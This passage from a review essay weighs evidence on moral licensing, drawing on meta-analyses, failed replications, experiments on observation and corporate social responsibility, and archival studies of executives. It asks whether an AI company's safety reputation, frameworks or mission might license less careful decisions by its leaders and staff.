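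Donnelly and colleagues also report that 16 of the 25 replications (64%) had results in the same direction as the original. The effects could be real but too small for the replications to confirm. The pattern could also be luck, since 25 coin tosses come up heads 16 or more times about 11% of the time.

Ferguson and colleagues, by contrast, collected as many studies as possible, including those that never used the word "licensing", for a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants. Their licensing effect of 0.25 appeared reliably only for negative acts such as cheating, while foot-in-the-door experiments with requests to help or donate averaged an effect of 0.44 toward consistency.

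The confidence interval printed for the licensing effect, 0.16 to 0.44, looks like a misprint. Such intervals normally extend about equally far on both sides of the estimate, as the others in the summary do, so with an estimate of 0.25 the upper limit should be about 0.34. Either version excludes zero, but the misprint would make the data seem compatible with a considerably larger effect. Like the averages from 2015 and 2017, the estimate could also be too high if null results on cheating and prejudice are missing from the record.

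The random sample partly fits Ferguson and colleagues' pattern. Its one clear licensing result and its marginal one, from a study by Greene and Low, both involved dishonesty, while the consistency results all came from studies of giving and environmental behaviour. If the pattern is real, it matters for AI companies, because cutting short a promised safety test is closer to cheating than to giving less to charity. However, the largest replications involving negative acts do not support it well. Urban and colleagues found no extra cheating among green shoppers, Xiao and colleagues found no licensing of prejudice, and the Many Labs 3 effect was only 0.15.

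### Objections to the failed replications

The replicators give several reasons why their experiments might have missed a real effect, including that many of them ran online. People who answer a survey alone at home may care less about appearing moral than students who hand their answers to an experimenter in a laboratory. In *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter #726*, their response to the reviewers of the finished paper, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had little reason to worry about their reputations. An executive who has to defend a decision to a board and to the press has much more reason to worry.

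This objection can't explain all the failures. The first two replications of Sachdeva and colleagues' work also failed, and they took place in a university laboratory with students at separate desks. Online participants were not unusually careless either, since a slightly smaller proportion ignored the writing instructions online (44%) than in the laboratory (49% and 56%). The objection applies more strongly to Donnelly and colleagues' sample, because they excluded every experiment that needed people to attend in person.

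Old materials may also have changed meaning. The statements about race in a 2011 questionnaire may strike people differently now, and Donnelly and colleagues left one replication out of their totals for this reason. The job applicant task may have a similar problem. Štěpán Bahník, who also worked on the green shopping replications, reviewed Xiao and colleagues' paper for Peer Community in Registered Reports. In his report, which appears in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024), he suggests that students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing the star applicant despite her sex or his race, while participants today may feel they are choosing the applicant because of it.

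The difference would matter because choosing someone because of their identity is more controversial than choosing them despite a prejudice, which looks fair. Bahník notes that participants in the new study picked the star applicant more often when the applicant was a woman or a Black man than when the applicant was a White man, which suggests that identity did influence them. Another reviewer, Marek Vranka, thinks this could explain the reversal. Hiring the woman may have reminded participants of arguments about positive discrimination, leading them to insist that sex should make no difference to the cement company either.

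Xiao and colleagues find these explanations plausible but can't test them. Participants said that choosing the outstanding Black candidate was moral when asked directly, but people may think of the choice in those terms only when asked. Xiao and colleagues conclude that if the task didn't give people moral credentials, either it never did, in which case the 2001 result was probably a false positive, or it once did but no longer does.

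If the second possibility is right, a good deed licenses people only while they think it deserves credit. A safety framework might give an AI company's executives less moral confidence once most of their competitors have one too. But changing attitudes don't explain the other failed replications well. Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments within five years, and the meaning of words like "generous" hardly changed in that time.

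Finally, the most convincing defence is that licensing might be real but small. An effect between 0.10 and 0.20 would fit both the Many Labs 3 result and Kuper and Bott's higher estimate, and would explain many of the null results. About 630 of the 940 people in the online replication were in the two groups that matter for licensing, which gave the experiment a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 but only about a 62% chance of detecting one of 0.18. It is therefore good evidence against the average from the first meta-analyses and the higher estimate for North America, but not against a small effect.

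A small effect could still change some decisions. Suppose that half of a group of executives would accept a questionable deal if they had no good record to think about, and that their willingness follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.15 would raise the proportion who accept from 50% to 56%, and an effect of 0.87 would raise it to 81%. The smaller increase would be almost impossible to notice in any single company, although it might add up over many decisions.

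Nobody has shown that the effect would be the same size, or even go in the same direction, for executives as for students and survey participants. An average of 0.15 could come from a slight tendency that nearly everyone shares, or from stronger licensing in some situations and consistency in others. The consistency results in Rotella and Barclay's study and in the random sample make the second explanation more likely.

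## Conditions under which people license and conditions under which they stay consistent

*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016) reviews experiments on both effects and concludes that people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how a good deed connects to their values. They tend to license themselves when they think concretely about what the deed accomplished, unless the next act would blatantly threaten an identity they cherish.

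Mullen and Monin also found that the evidence for a switch between the two patterns was weak. Many studies found that some condition changed the effect of a good deed, but almost none found significant licensing and significant consistency in the same experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control group gives $5 to charity, people who think concretely about a good deed give $4.50, and people who think abstractly about it give $5.50. The $1 difference between the last two groups could be significant even if neither group differs significantly from the control group. The experiment would then show that the way people think about a good deed affects how much they give, but not that either way of thinking produces licensing or consistency.

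Testing whether a condition changes licensing also takes far more people than testing whether licensing occurs. If the true effect were 0.18 standard deviations in one condition and zero in the other, an experiment would need about 970 people in each of four groups, or nearly 3,900 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Donnelly and colleagues estimate that the typical original study in their sample had a 59% chance of detecting the effect it reported. They recommend that researchers find one reliable demonstration of licensing before they look for its limits.

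### How people think about the good deed

In *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, Conway and Peetz (2012) asked participants to recall moral or immoral actions in either concrete or abstract terms, then measured their willingness to give real money to charity. "I sorted tins at the food bank on Saturday" would be a concrete description of a good deed, and "I help people who have less than I do" an abstract one. After concrete recall, participants tended to compensate, so good deeds led to less giving than bad ones. After abstract recall, they tended to act in line with what they had remembered. Conway and Peetz think that a concrete memory prompts people to regulate their behaviour, while an abstract one makes them think about who they are. They also reported that recalling recent deeds led to compensation, while recalling distant ones led to consistency.

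A comparison between good and bad deeds can't establish licensing without a neutral baseline. Rotella and Barclay (2020) repeated the experiment in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* and found the opposite result for recent deeds.

Susewind and Hoelzl (2014), as summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, made a related distinction, finding licensing when people thought about progress and consistency when they thought about commitment. For example, a woman who has cycled to work for a month might ease off if she thinks she is well on the way to living sustainably, but continue if she thinks the cycling shows how much she cares about the environment.

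An experiment by Mann and Kawakami shows how progress might license prejudice. Participants who were falsely told that they were becoming less prejudiced then sat farther away from a Black person who was working with the experimenters. Ferguson and colleagues could not decide how to classify this experiment, because the feedback was about progress towards being a certain kind of person, which should also have made participants think about their identity. An executive who reads that her company leads a safety ranking could likewise take the news as being about progress or about identity.

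### What the good deed cost

*Paying to Be Nice* (Gneezy, Imas and colleagues, 2012) argues that people learn about themselves from what they give up. Someone who pays to do a good deed concludes that they are generous and acts accordingly. A free good deed gives them little evidence about themselves, so they are less likely to stay consistent and may license instead. Gneezy and colleagues report that a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported this. Heger notes in *Altruism begets altruism* that Gneezy and colleagues randomly assigned people to make a costly donation, which rules out the possibility that the donors were more ethical to begin with.

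Alex Imas, one of the researchers, presented another finding to charity fundraisers (UK Fundraising, 2014). People worked harder for charity than for themselves when the reward for a task was small, but harder for themselves when it was much larger. This suggests that personal gain can matter more than the wish to do good, although the study did not test licensing. Licensing experiments usually involve small sums or hypothetical choices, whereas an AI company's decisions may involve billions of dollars.

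Ferguson and colleagues tested the effect of sacrifice indirectly, by assuming that deeds people really performed required more of it than deeds they only imagined. Imagined deeds produced licensing, with an average effect of 0.17, and real deeds produced consistency, at -0.16 (negative values mean consistency). This fits the theory, but 37 of the 75 results for real deeds came from foot-in-the-door experiments, which averaged -0.44. Without those, the remaining results for real deeds average about 0.11 when weighted equally, which is slight licensing.

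Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, pooled 115 licensing experiments with 21,770 participants. Their results also suggest that foot-in-the-door studies explain the difference. In their data, real deeds had an effect of 0.26 and imagined ones 0.24. The foot-in-the-door studies fit the theory poorly, because they begin with a small favour, which should license people if deeds that demand little do. However, Ferguson and colleagues cite an earlier review in which larger first requests led to more consistency than smaller ones. It is therefore plausible but unproven that how much a deed demands of people affects whether they license or stay consistent.

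### Whether one theory can explain the conditions

Effron and Conway (2015) proposed that all these conditions work by affecting whether a good deed makes people think of morality as part of who they are. Abstract thinking, commitment and deeds that require sacrifice should make people consistent because they bring this identity to mind. Concrete thinking, progress and deeds that require no sacrifice should allow licensing because they keep attention on the act. Effron and Conway add that tired people may license themselves more because they may lack the energy to connect the act with their identity.

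When Ferguson and colleagues tested this theory across the literature, experiments that emphasised identity had an average effect of -0.06, and those that emphasised the deed had an average effect of 0.04. The difference of 0.10 was in the predicted direction, but its confidence interval ran from -0.04 to 0.23, so the true difference could easily be zero.

That test may be too harsh. Ferguson and colleagues classed a deed as behaviour-focused if participants simply performed it, which probably describes most foot-in-the-door experiments. If it describes all 37, the other behaviour-focused results average roughly 0.19, well above the -0.06 for identity. Leaving out the foot-in-the-door studies therefore makes the identity theory look better and the theory about cost look worse. But those studies are valid tests of what happens after a good deed, so a theory that works only without them is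 incomplete. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern.

Ambiguity has even less support as a condition. Rotella and colleagues had predicted more licensing when the second act was ambiguous. Their coders rated, on a four-point scale, how much each act revealed about a person's character. Cheating for money was at the clear end, and choosing a White candidate over an equally qualified Black one was at the ambiguous end. From clearest to most ambiguous, the average effects were 0.18, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.27, and the differences were not significant. The coders may have seen the acts differently from the participants, so this is weak evidence against the theory, but it gives no reason to think people license only the choices they can explain away.

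Rotella and colleagues' meta-analysis, like the earlier ones, left out conditions in which the original researchers expected no licensing, so it could not properly test how abstract thinking or distant deeds affect licensing.

### Being watched

Rotella and colleagues mainly asked whether people license themselves more when others can see what they do. An audience should make little difference if licensing comes from self-image, because people know about their own good deeds even when no one saw them. If licensing comes from reputation, a good deed should license people mainly in front of others.

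Two coders sorted the experiments by how closely anyone watched the participants, without calculating the effect sizes, and agreed almost perfectly. Participants counted as unobserved if they were alone in a laboratory or online, partly observed if they shared a classroom or laboratory, and explicitly observed if they answered directly to an experimenter or knew that someone would see their answers.

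| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average effect | Effect after bias correction | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | -0.01 | 0.11 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 |

The correction for publication bias combines 36 statistical models. Half of them assume that licensing exists and half that it doesn't. They also differ in their assumptions about publication bias and about how much the effect varies between studies. Models that fit the data better get more weight in the final estimate.

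A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The Bayes factor of 9.14 for explicit observation means the results were about nine times as probable if licensing exists under observation as if it doesn't. A value of 1 would favour neither hypothesis, and 0.11 means the results were about nine times as probable without licensing. Rotella and colleagues call values between 3 and 10 moderate evidence for an effect, and values between 1/10 and 1/3 moderate evidence against one.

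The probability that an effect exists depends on both the Bayes factor and how plausible the effect was beforehand. Someone who had given licensing under observation a 50% chance would now be about 90% confident in it. Someone who had given it a 20% chance, perhaps because of the failed replications, would start with odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the Bayes factor of 9.14 gives about 2.3 to 1, or 70%.

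The evidence against licensing in private may be weaker than the table suggests. Rotella and colleagues give a Bayes factor of 0.11 in their abstract and their table of results, but 0.36 in the text. The same table gives a 26% probability that the effect exists, which matches 0.36 much better. On their scale, 0.36 is only weak evidence against an effect, and they call the evidence about self-image inconclusive.

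### Why reputation would license people

Rotella and colleagues suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to build. A newcomer has to behave very well to impress people, but someone with a good reputation can behave slightly less well and keep it, as long as they don't look immoral or hypocritical. They can do this without being aware of it.

This account implies that scrutiny could increase licensing and improve behaviour at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people give $4 to charity when nobody is watching, regardless of their record. When others are watching, people without a record give $6 to make a good impression, while those who have just done a good deed feel that $5 is enough. Those who did the good deed show licensing because they give less than people without a record, but they still give more than they would in private. Similarly, an AI company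 known for safety might take less care than an unknown competitor trying to earn the same reputation, and both might take more care than they would without scrutiny.

The reputation account also predicts that a good deed won't license people in front of an audience that doesn't know about it. Experiments that varied the audience directly have conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues report that Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing only when both acts were public, and consistency when the first act was private, which fits the account. But Greene and Low found licensing only when participants thought their later misconduct would be private, and Monin and Miller found licensing in a 30-student experiment even when the second audience seemed unaware of the good deed.

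Rotella and colleagues suggest that the shift to online experiments is one reason so many replications have failed. In their data, the average effect was 0.30 in person and 0.09 online, and the online effect was not reliably different from zero. Among unobserved participants, the effect was still larger in person (0.25) than online (0.06), though this difference narrowly missed significance. None of the four figures corrects for publication bias.

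However, Donnelly and colleagues' one or two licensing results came from online replications. If they are real, people can license themselves without anyone watching. An audience might also strengthen licensing through self-image. Someone who does a good deed in front of others may think about what it says about them, while someone who does it alone may soon forget it. Rotella and colleagues doubt that people automatically reflect on their self-image after a good deed, so an audience might prompt them to.

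### Whether observation causes the difference

Rotella and colleagues compared experiments that different researchers had designed for other purposes, so something other than observation could explain the larger effects in experiments where participants were observed.

Sample size is the most obvious candidate explanation. The explicitly observed experiments averaged about 50 people per effect, and the unobserved ones about 219. With 25 people in each of two groups, an effect has to reach about 0.57 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.13 and only significant licensing results were reported, those results would average about 0.69, close to the 0.65 that Rotella and colleagues found.

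But publication bias that strong is hard to believe, because only about 6% of such experiments would produce a significant licensing result. Researchers would have had to run about 180 to get 11. A milder bias is more plausible, particularly if researchers also tried several analyses and reported the most favourable. Rotella and colleagues found only weak evidence of publication bias among the observed experiments, although 11 results are too few to rule it out.

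They checked several other explanations. When they analysed observation, location and publication status together, explicit observation still predicted larger effects, but location no longer did. The result also held when they allowed for the type of good deed, kept only experiments with a neutral control group, or dropped experiments in which the level of observation changed between the two acts. They preregistered their main prediction and later replaced the planned analysis with a more suitable one, but both analyses gave the same pattern.

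These checks cover only the differences that Rotella and colleagues measured. The researchers did not rate the quality of the studies, and they had too few studies to test combinations of features. They argue that no confounding factor could explain the result, because observation had a larger effect than anything else they assessed. That argument is too strong, since a factor they did not assess could have a larger effect.

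The estimate is also uncertain. After correction, the interval for observed experiments runs from 0.00 to 0.79, so the true effect could be zero or larger than almost any other in this literature. Five of the six analyses with different starting assumptions supported an effect, and one gave slight evidence against it. A large experiment that randomly assigned people to act in public or in private, with a neutral control group in each condition, would provide much stronger evidence.

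### What the conditions predict for safety credentials

None of these experiments tested a company's safety credentials. Ferguson and colleagues excluded decisions by organisations and included only experiments in which both acts took place in one session, but years can separate a company's founding from a decision to release a product. Most observers in Rotella and colleagues' data were strangers to the participants, whereas a board may have known a chief executive for a decade. The predictions below are therefore extrapolations, and they apply best to people who earned the credential themselves.

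The clearest contrast is between actions that required a sacrifice and those that did not. Founders who gave up well-paid jobs to build a safer company should see safety as part of who they are and stay consistent. Executives who only approved a public statement about safety have given up little, so the statement is more likely to license less careful behavior later. A safety framework that required little sacrifice when it was adopted can begin to encourage consistency if the company later loses sales by following it.

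Public scrutiny could encourage either licensing or consistency. It gives executives an audience that knows about their good record, and on Rotella and colleagues' account, this lets them relax their standards a little. But the same audience may include critics who compare each decision with the company's promises, and a choice that looks hypocritical would damage the reputation that was supposed to excuse it.

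| Condition | Reputation for safety | Published safety framework | Founding mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete or abstract thinking | Licensing if leaders think about a recent success; consistency if they think about the values behind it | Licensing if they think of the document as a finished task; consistency if they think about its principles | Consistency, because a mission is abstract and often dates from years ago |
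| Progress or commitment | Licensing if being ahead of competitors feels like progress | Licensing if publication feels like progress; consistency if the document feels like a promise | Consistency, because a mission is a long-term commitment |
| Cost of the good deed | Consistency if the company gave up sales to earn it; licensing if it came cheaply | Licensing if the company has only published it; consistency if obeying it has been expensive | Consistency if the founders made a real sacrifice; licensing if they only wrote a statement |
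| Ambiguity of the later choice | Licensing for many choices, because a reputation forbids nothing specific | Licensing where the wording is vague; no licensing where a choice plainly breaks a rule | Licensing for many choices, because a broad mission can justify them |
| Public scrutiny | Unclear: admirers may excuse a lapse, but a visible one could destroy the reputation | Unclear: publication earns credit, but critics can check decisions against the text | Unclear: the mission earns goodwill, but critics can quote it against the company |

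## Licensing through an employer's good deeds, among staff and executives

Most people at an AI company did not earn its safety credentials themselves, so any moral licence they get from those credentials would have to be vicarious, meaning it comes from the good deeds of their group or employer. An engineer who started last month, for example, might find it easier to cut corners because colleagues she has never met once delayed a launch for safety reasons.

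### Borrowing a group's record

Five experiments on prejudice support the idea. In one, participants who heard that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to say that a job suited White people better than African Americans. In another, participants learned that members of their group had chosen a Hispanic applicant in an earlier task. They then gave a Hispanic applicant more discriminatory ratings for a job stereotypically associated with White workers. In a third, other people's good conduct improved participants' moral self-image, and this improvement statistically explained their later ratings.

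In the last two experiments, participants who felt strongly attached to their group expressed more prejudice after it had behaved well. This suggests that staff who care about an AI company's mission would take more moral license from its good record than staff who only want the salary.

But attachment could also have the opposite effect. If people stay consistent when morality is part of their identity, as one theory holds, an engineer who thinks "we are the careful company" will treat carefulness as a standard she has to meet. The five experiments also used hiring judgements like Monin and Miller's, and Xiao and colleagues found no consistent licensing from participants' own good deeds in that type of task. Someone else's good deed would presumably license people less than their own, so the vicarious results need large replications before anyone relies on them.

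### Two experiments on employees

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is voluntary activity by a firm to benefit society, such as giving to charity. Two field experiments on whether CSR affects how honestly people work for the firm had opposite results.

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short jobs, without telling them they were in an experiment. Most workers had to transcribe ten scanned images of German text for $1.20, with a tenth of it paid in advance. They could report an image as illegible, skip it, and still get full pay. About 90% of the images were easy to read, so workers could save a lot of effort by lying. List and Momeni counted people as shirking if they called a readable image illegible, or took the advance and never finished.

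Some workers also read that the firm gave the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. One version of the message added that it did so "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Two groups saw a message after accepting the job, and a third saw the version without that line before deciding whether to accept.

| What workers read | Workers | Share who shirked |
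|---|---|---|
| Nothing about charity | 502 | 20.9% |
| The firm donates | 507 | 24.7% |
| The firm donates on behalf of all workers | 505 | 27.1% |
| The firm donates (shown before they accepted) | 500 | 22.6% |

List and Momeni pooled the two groups that saw the message after accepting. In these groups 25.9% of workers shirked, a share 24% higher than in the group that read nothing about charity. If willingness to shirk follows a bell curve, the effect size is about 0.16, close to the 0.15 that Many Labs 3 found for Monin and Miller's experiment. The clearest change was in the share of workers who falsely reported that images were illegible, which rose from 5.6% to 8.7%. The share who took the advance and disappeared rose only from 15.9% to 17.8%, which could easily be chance.

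Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, object that the effect was statistically significant only when the firm donated "on behalf of all workers". They argue that List and Momeni wrote this phrase to bring out moral licensing, and that real firms rarely use such wording.

The figures support part of this objection. If the plain message had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the table would appear about 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the "on behalf of" message. However, the two messages did not differ reliably. Detecting a gap between 24.7% and 27.1% would take roughly 5,200 workers in each group. List and Momeni planned for groups large enough to detect a rise of about 30%, but the rise with the plain message was 18%. Their experiment therefore can't establish whether plain wording has a smaller effect or none.

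The published version, List and Momeni (2021), doesn't settle the matter because it appears to rest on the same comparison. It reports that 24% more employees shirked in an experiment with more than 1,500 workers. Comparing the group without a charity message to the two pooled groups also gives a 24% rise, among 1,514 workers. The published abstract is more cautious about the cause, describing the data as "consonant with" a model of moral licensing.

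The group that read about the donation before accepting is the closest match for an AI company's staff, who usually know about its mission before they join. Its shirking rate was not reliably higher than that of the group without a message. The rate for all three charity groups combined is 24.8%, and the difference from the group without a message is no longer significant by the usual test (p is about 0.08). About 95% of workers accepted the job whether or not they had read about the donation, so we can learn little from this part of the experiment about people who choose an employer for its values.

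In this experiment the employer, not the workers, donated to charity, so any licence the workers gained was vicarious. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022) incorrectly describes the workers as donating cash themselves, which would make the result ordinary licensing.

Burbano and Chiles also hired workers on Mechanical Turk and asked each to make five market research calls for a company that sold glasses. Half read that the company gave a pair to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, and the other half read that customers got a second pair free. Unknown to the workers, Burbano and Chiles owned all the phone numbers and sent every call to voicemail, so they could tell who had called and who had only claimed to.

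More than 60% of the 691 workers in the analysis misreported something. Those who read about the gifts to children falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, after adjustment for characteristics such as gender and income. Signing a pledge to report honestly had a similar effect, at 0.54 fewer. Without the adjustment, the difference for the gifts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The gifts also made no difference to how often workers told the more serious lie of inventing survey answers to claim a bonus. The experiment is decent but not strong evidence that an employer's good deeds can reduce minor dishonesty.

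### Why the two experiments might disagree

List and Momeni's mathematical model shows how an employer's generosity could have either effect. A worker cheats up to the point where the gain from cheating a little more equals the extra guilt plus the goodwill they feel towards the employer:

B′(X) = ∂G/∂X + A

How much a worker cheats depends on the benefit to the worker, guilt, and goodwill toward the employer. An employer's generosity can lower guilt by making the worker feel like part of something good, which is the licensing effect. It can also raise goodwill, because the worker doesn't want to hurt a kind employer. Cheating increases if guilt falls by more than goodwill rises.

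Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker saves 10 cents' worth of effort by calling a readable image illegible. Guilt counts for 7 cents and goodwill for 4, a total of 11, so the worker stays honest. If a donation lowers guilt to 5 and raises goodwill to 4.5, the total drops to 9.5 and the worker cheats. If the donation lowers guilt to 5 but raises goodwill to 7, the total rises to 12 and the worker has more reason to be honest than before.

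The wording of the messages may affect which change is larger. Donating on workers' behalf gives them some of the credit, while giving glasses to children credits only the company. Before their field experiment, Burbano and Chiles surveyed about 200 full-time employees on what they would do in a similar job. People who read about the gifts were no more likely than others to say that they were doing good by working there, so they had little moral credit from the company with which to excuse bad behavior. An AI company that tells its staff they are all working for the benefit of humanity is closer to the "on behalf of all workers" message.

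Cynicism is another possible reason for shirking. *The Catch-22 of CSR* (Kurczy, 2018) reports an argument by Stephan Meier, a professor at Columbia Business School, that employees may work less if they suspect a selfish motive behind a company's good works. In Burbano and Chiles' survey, the gifts had no overall effect on how willing people were to misreport calls. But they raised this willingness by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale among people who didn't believe the company was doing good, and lowered it by 0.44 among those who did. Licensing requires a deed that the worker thinks is good, so a worker who shirks because the donation looks like advertising isn't licensing.

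The survey did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who already intend to lie have a reason to think badly of their employer. Still, it suggests that an AI company's safety framework could increase misconduct among staff who consider it a publicity exercise and encourage honesty among those who take it seriously.

One result in the field experiment does look like licensing. Workers who said they volunteered for charities lied more about their calls. This would be licensing from their own good deeds rather than their employer's. But Burbano and Chiles asked about volunteering after the job, and workers who had lied about their calls may also have lied about volunteering.

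### Executives and their companies' records

Research on executives relies more on company records. In *License to Ill* (2013), Ormiston and Wong tested whether a firm's socially responsible acts predict later acts that harm employees, customers or other stakeholders. According to Nealon's summary for the University of California, they started with the 2002 Fortune 500 list of large US companies and kept the 49 firms whose chief executives had been the subject of at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words. They found roughly one irresponsible act for every five earlier responsible ones.

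The relationship was stronger when the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public. Bouzzine and Lueg report that Ormiston and Wong found no significant effect among chief executives who did this less. But people who display their morality may behave worse in general. In a survey of 422 people, Buchanan, Steele-Johnson and colleagues (*To be or 'ought' to be*, 2021) found more unethical behaviour among those who displayed a moral identity, and less among those for whom morality was an inner conviction.

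Forty-nine firms is a small sample, and choosing them by press coverage may bias the results. Journalists watch some firms more closely than others, and the good and bad acts of closely watched firms are both more likely to end up in a database. This could produce a correlation between responsible and irresponsible acts even if no executive felt licensed.

Nealon illustrates the finding with the oil company BP, whose situation was close to that of an AI company with a reputation for safety. In 2008, BP's chief executive announced that its safety record was among the best in the industry. In 2010, managers missed warning signs on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and an explosion killed 11 people. But missing the signs doesn't show that the managers felt entitled to ignore them. BP is also a well-known example because of the disaster, and companies with good safety records and no disasters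 don't appear in summaries like this.

*Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) compares firms before and after their chief executives win prestigious awards. Pollution was about 14% higher after an award, and the increase was greater when the chief executive had more pay in shares. Higher pollution went with better financial results, so executives with more shares had more to gain from it. This fits the argument that a good record makes people more comfortable acting on a motive they already have. AI executives with large shareholdings would have a similar motive.

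However, winning an award may not count as a good deed. Judges are also likely to favour chief executives whose firms are growing, and a growing firm may pollute more because it produces more. Unless the comparison fully accounts for growth, the 14% could include pollution that would have happened without the award.

Chief executives seem to feel that their company's moral standing is partly their own, which vicarious licensing requires. In *Social responsibility beyond the corporate*, Lungeanu and Weber (2021) followed 1,109 chief executives connected with 677 corporations and 309 charitable foundations from 2003 to 2011. When a firm's social record was poor, its chief executive tended to compensate by joining the board of a particular foundation. This is evidence of moral compensation, and it doesn't establish that a good company record leads to licensing.

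Some evidence also supports consistency. In the University of Melbourne's *Outside the Boardroom*, the accounting researcher Kuang describes a study with Cardinaels and Zhang which found that firms led by charitable chief executives treated their stakeholders better. Kuang thinks such people are more likely to act ethically in the first place. That would explain the result even if the charity work itself had no effect. Differences in character between chief executives can therefore hide a licensing effect, just as press coverage can create the appearance of one.

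### Regression to the mean

A company's social responsibility score can also fall after a good year even if no one's standards have changed. The score depends partly on how the company usually behaves and partly on luck, such as whether an accident happened or a rating agency noticed a complaint. Companies with very high scores have usually had good luck as well as good conduct, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Their next scores will therefore be lower on average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

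The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between firms. Suppose it is 0.7, and a firm scores 10 points above its norm. On average, 7 of those points (0.7 × 10) are lasting and 3 are luck. Luck averages zero the following year, so we expect the firm's score to fall by 3 points. Likewise, a firm that scores 10 points below its norm should rise by 3. A researcher could mistake the fall for moral licensing and the rise for moral compensation.

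The most detailed archival study of the subject is *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, by Perkins, Liu and colleagues. They propose that managers feel more moral when their company exceeds its social target and then allow it to behave worse, and that when the company falls short, managers feel less moral and try to make up for it. The target combines the company's own past scores with those of its competitors. Most of the archival analyses use 7,412 yearly observations of companies.

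The paper's supplement, *Managerial Moral Self-Regulation and the Microfoundations of Corporate Social (Ir)Responsibility*, gives results for several versions of the analysis, each with about 8,800 observations. The table shows the coefficients from two of them, multiplied by 10 to give the expected change for a firm 10 points from its target.

| Firm's starting position | Score that changes | Comparing firms within an industry | Comparing each firm with its own average |
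|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points above target | Responsibility | -1.3 | -2.3 |
| 10 points above target | Irresponsibility | +5.1 | +9.6 |
| 10 points below target | Responsibility | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| 10 points below target | Irresponsibility | -4.3 | -7.7 |

Firms move back towards the target from both sides, as regression to the mean would predict. The responsibility changes in the first version are smaller than the 3 points in the worked example, so a reliability of about 0.8 or 0.9 could produce them without any licensing. The irresponsibility changes are larger, but scandals are rare and erratic, so a more normal year is likely to follow a quiet one.

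The difference between the two versions also fits this explanation. Comparing each firm with its own average removes lasting differences between firms, so luck makes up more of the remaining variation and scores should return towards the target more strongly. All four changes are nearly twice as large in that version. However, licensing could also produce this pattern if managers judge their company by its own past.

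Perkins and colleagues checked their results with a separate index of reputational risk, which runs from 0 to 100. Firms with less risk than their target later became riskier, by about 1.06 points for each point of difference. In the simple model above, luck alone could account for at most 1 point per point of difference. But they used the same index to measure both the starting position and the later change, and a firm near zero can hardly become less risky, so this check doesn't remove the problem.

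Other results are harder to attribute to luck. The decline in responsibility after a good year was steeper under chief executives who valued achievement and control. It was less steep in firms with more short-term institutional investors, who presumably give managers less freedom to act on their moral feelings. There is no obvious reason for luck to depend on a chief executive's values, so these differences are some evidence for a psychological cause. But they could also arise if scores are more reliable for some types of firm than others.

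Scores from the year before would help separate the two explanations. If a firm's usual conduct is stable and luck raised its score to 10 points above the norm, it should have averaged about 7 points above the norm both the year before and the year after. Licensing predicts an extra decline only afterwards. The same check would be useful for an AI company that led one edition of the AI Safety Index and slipped in the next.

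### What managers do when a company looks good

Perkins and colleagues also ran experiments, which avoid regression to the mean because they randomly assign who hears good news about a company. In the first, 415 participants made decisions for a company after learning that its social record was better or worse than its target. A neutral group learned nothing about the record. Participants who heard the good news accepted more pollution than the neutral group, with an average score of 43.5 against 35.8. The effect size is about 0.34, larger than Many Labs 3 found for a person's own good deed. But the good-news group gave almost exactly as much to charity as the neutral group.

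Later experiments did not produce the same pattern. In one, 81 participants imagined running three companies with different social records. They felt more moral running the company with the good record (average moral self-image 6.7) than the neutral one (5.4), which supports the claim that a company's record affects how its managers see themselves. But participants were no more willing to make an irresponsible choice for the company with the good record.

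The next table shows how a good company record, or a high moral self-image, affected people compared with a neutral group.

| Experiment | Participants | Support for social causes | Irresponsible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's record varied | 415 | No reliable effect | Licensing |
| Three companies each | 81 | Licensing | No reliable effect |
| Three companies each, reworded | 88 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
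| Moral self-image varied, managers | 235 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Moral self-image varied, students | 689 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

In the reworded experiment, participants who answered the question about social causes first did show less support for those causes after good news. Perkins and colleagues had not planned this comparison and advise caution about it.

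In a final experiment with 287 participants, researchers led some people to feel highly moral and others to feel less moral. The first group gave less to charity, but the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't separate licensing from compensation. The first group was also less willing to use a questionable, cheaper supplier (32.6 compared with 42.7, an effect size of about 0.40), which points towards consistency.

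The results for irresponsible choices are the ones relevant to a company deciding whether to break a safety commitment. One of the five experiments with a neutral group found licensing in these choices, and the experiment without a neutral group found the opposite. Perkins and colleagues conclude that moral self-image affects giving more consistently than it affects irresponsible acts. Their participants also spent only a few minutes imagining that they ran a company, with nothing of their own at risk.

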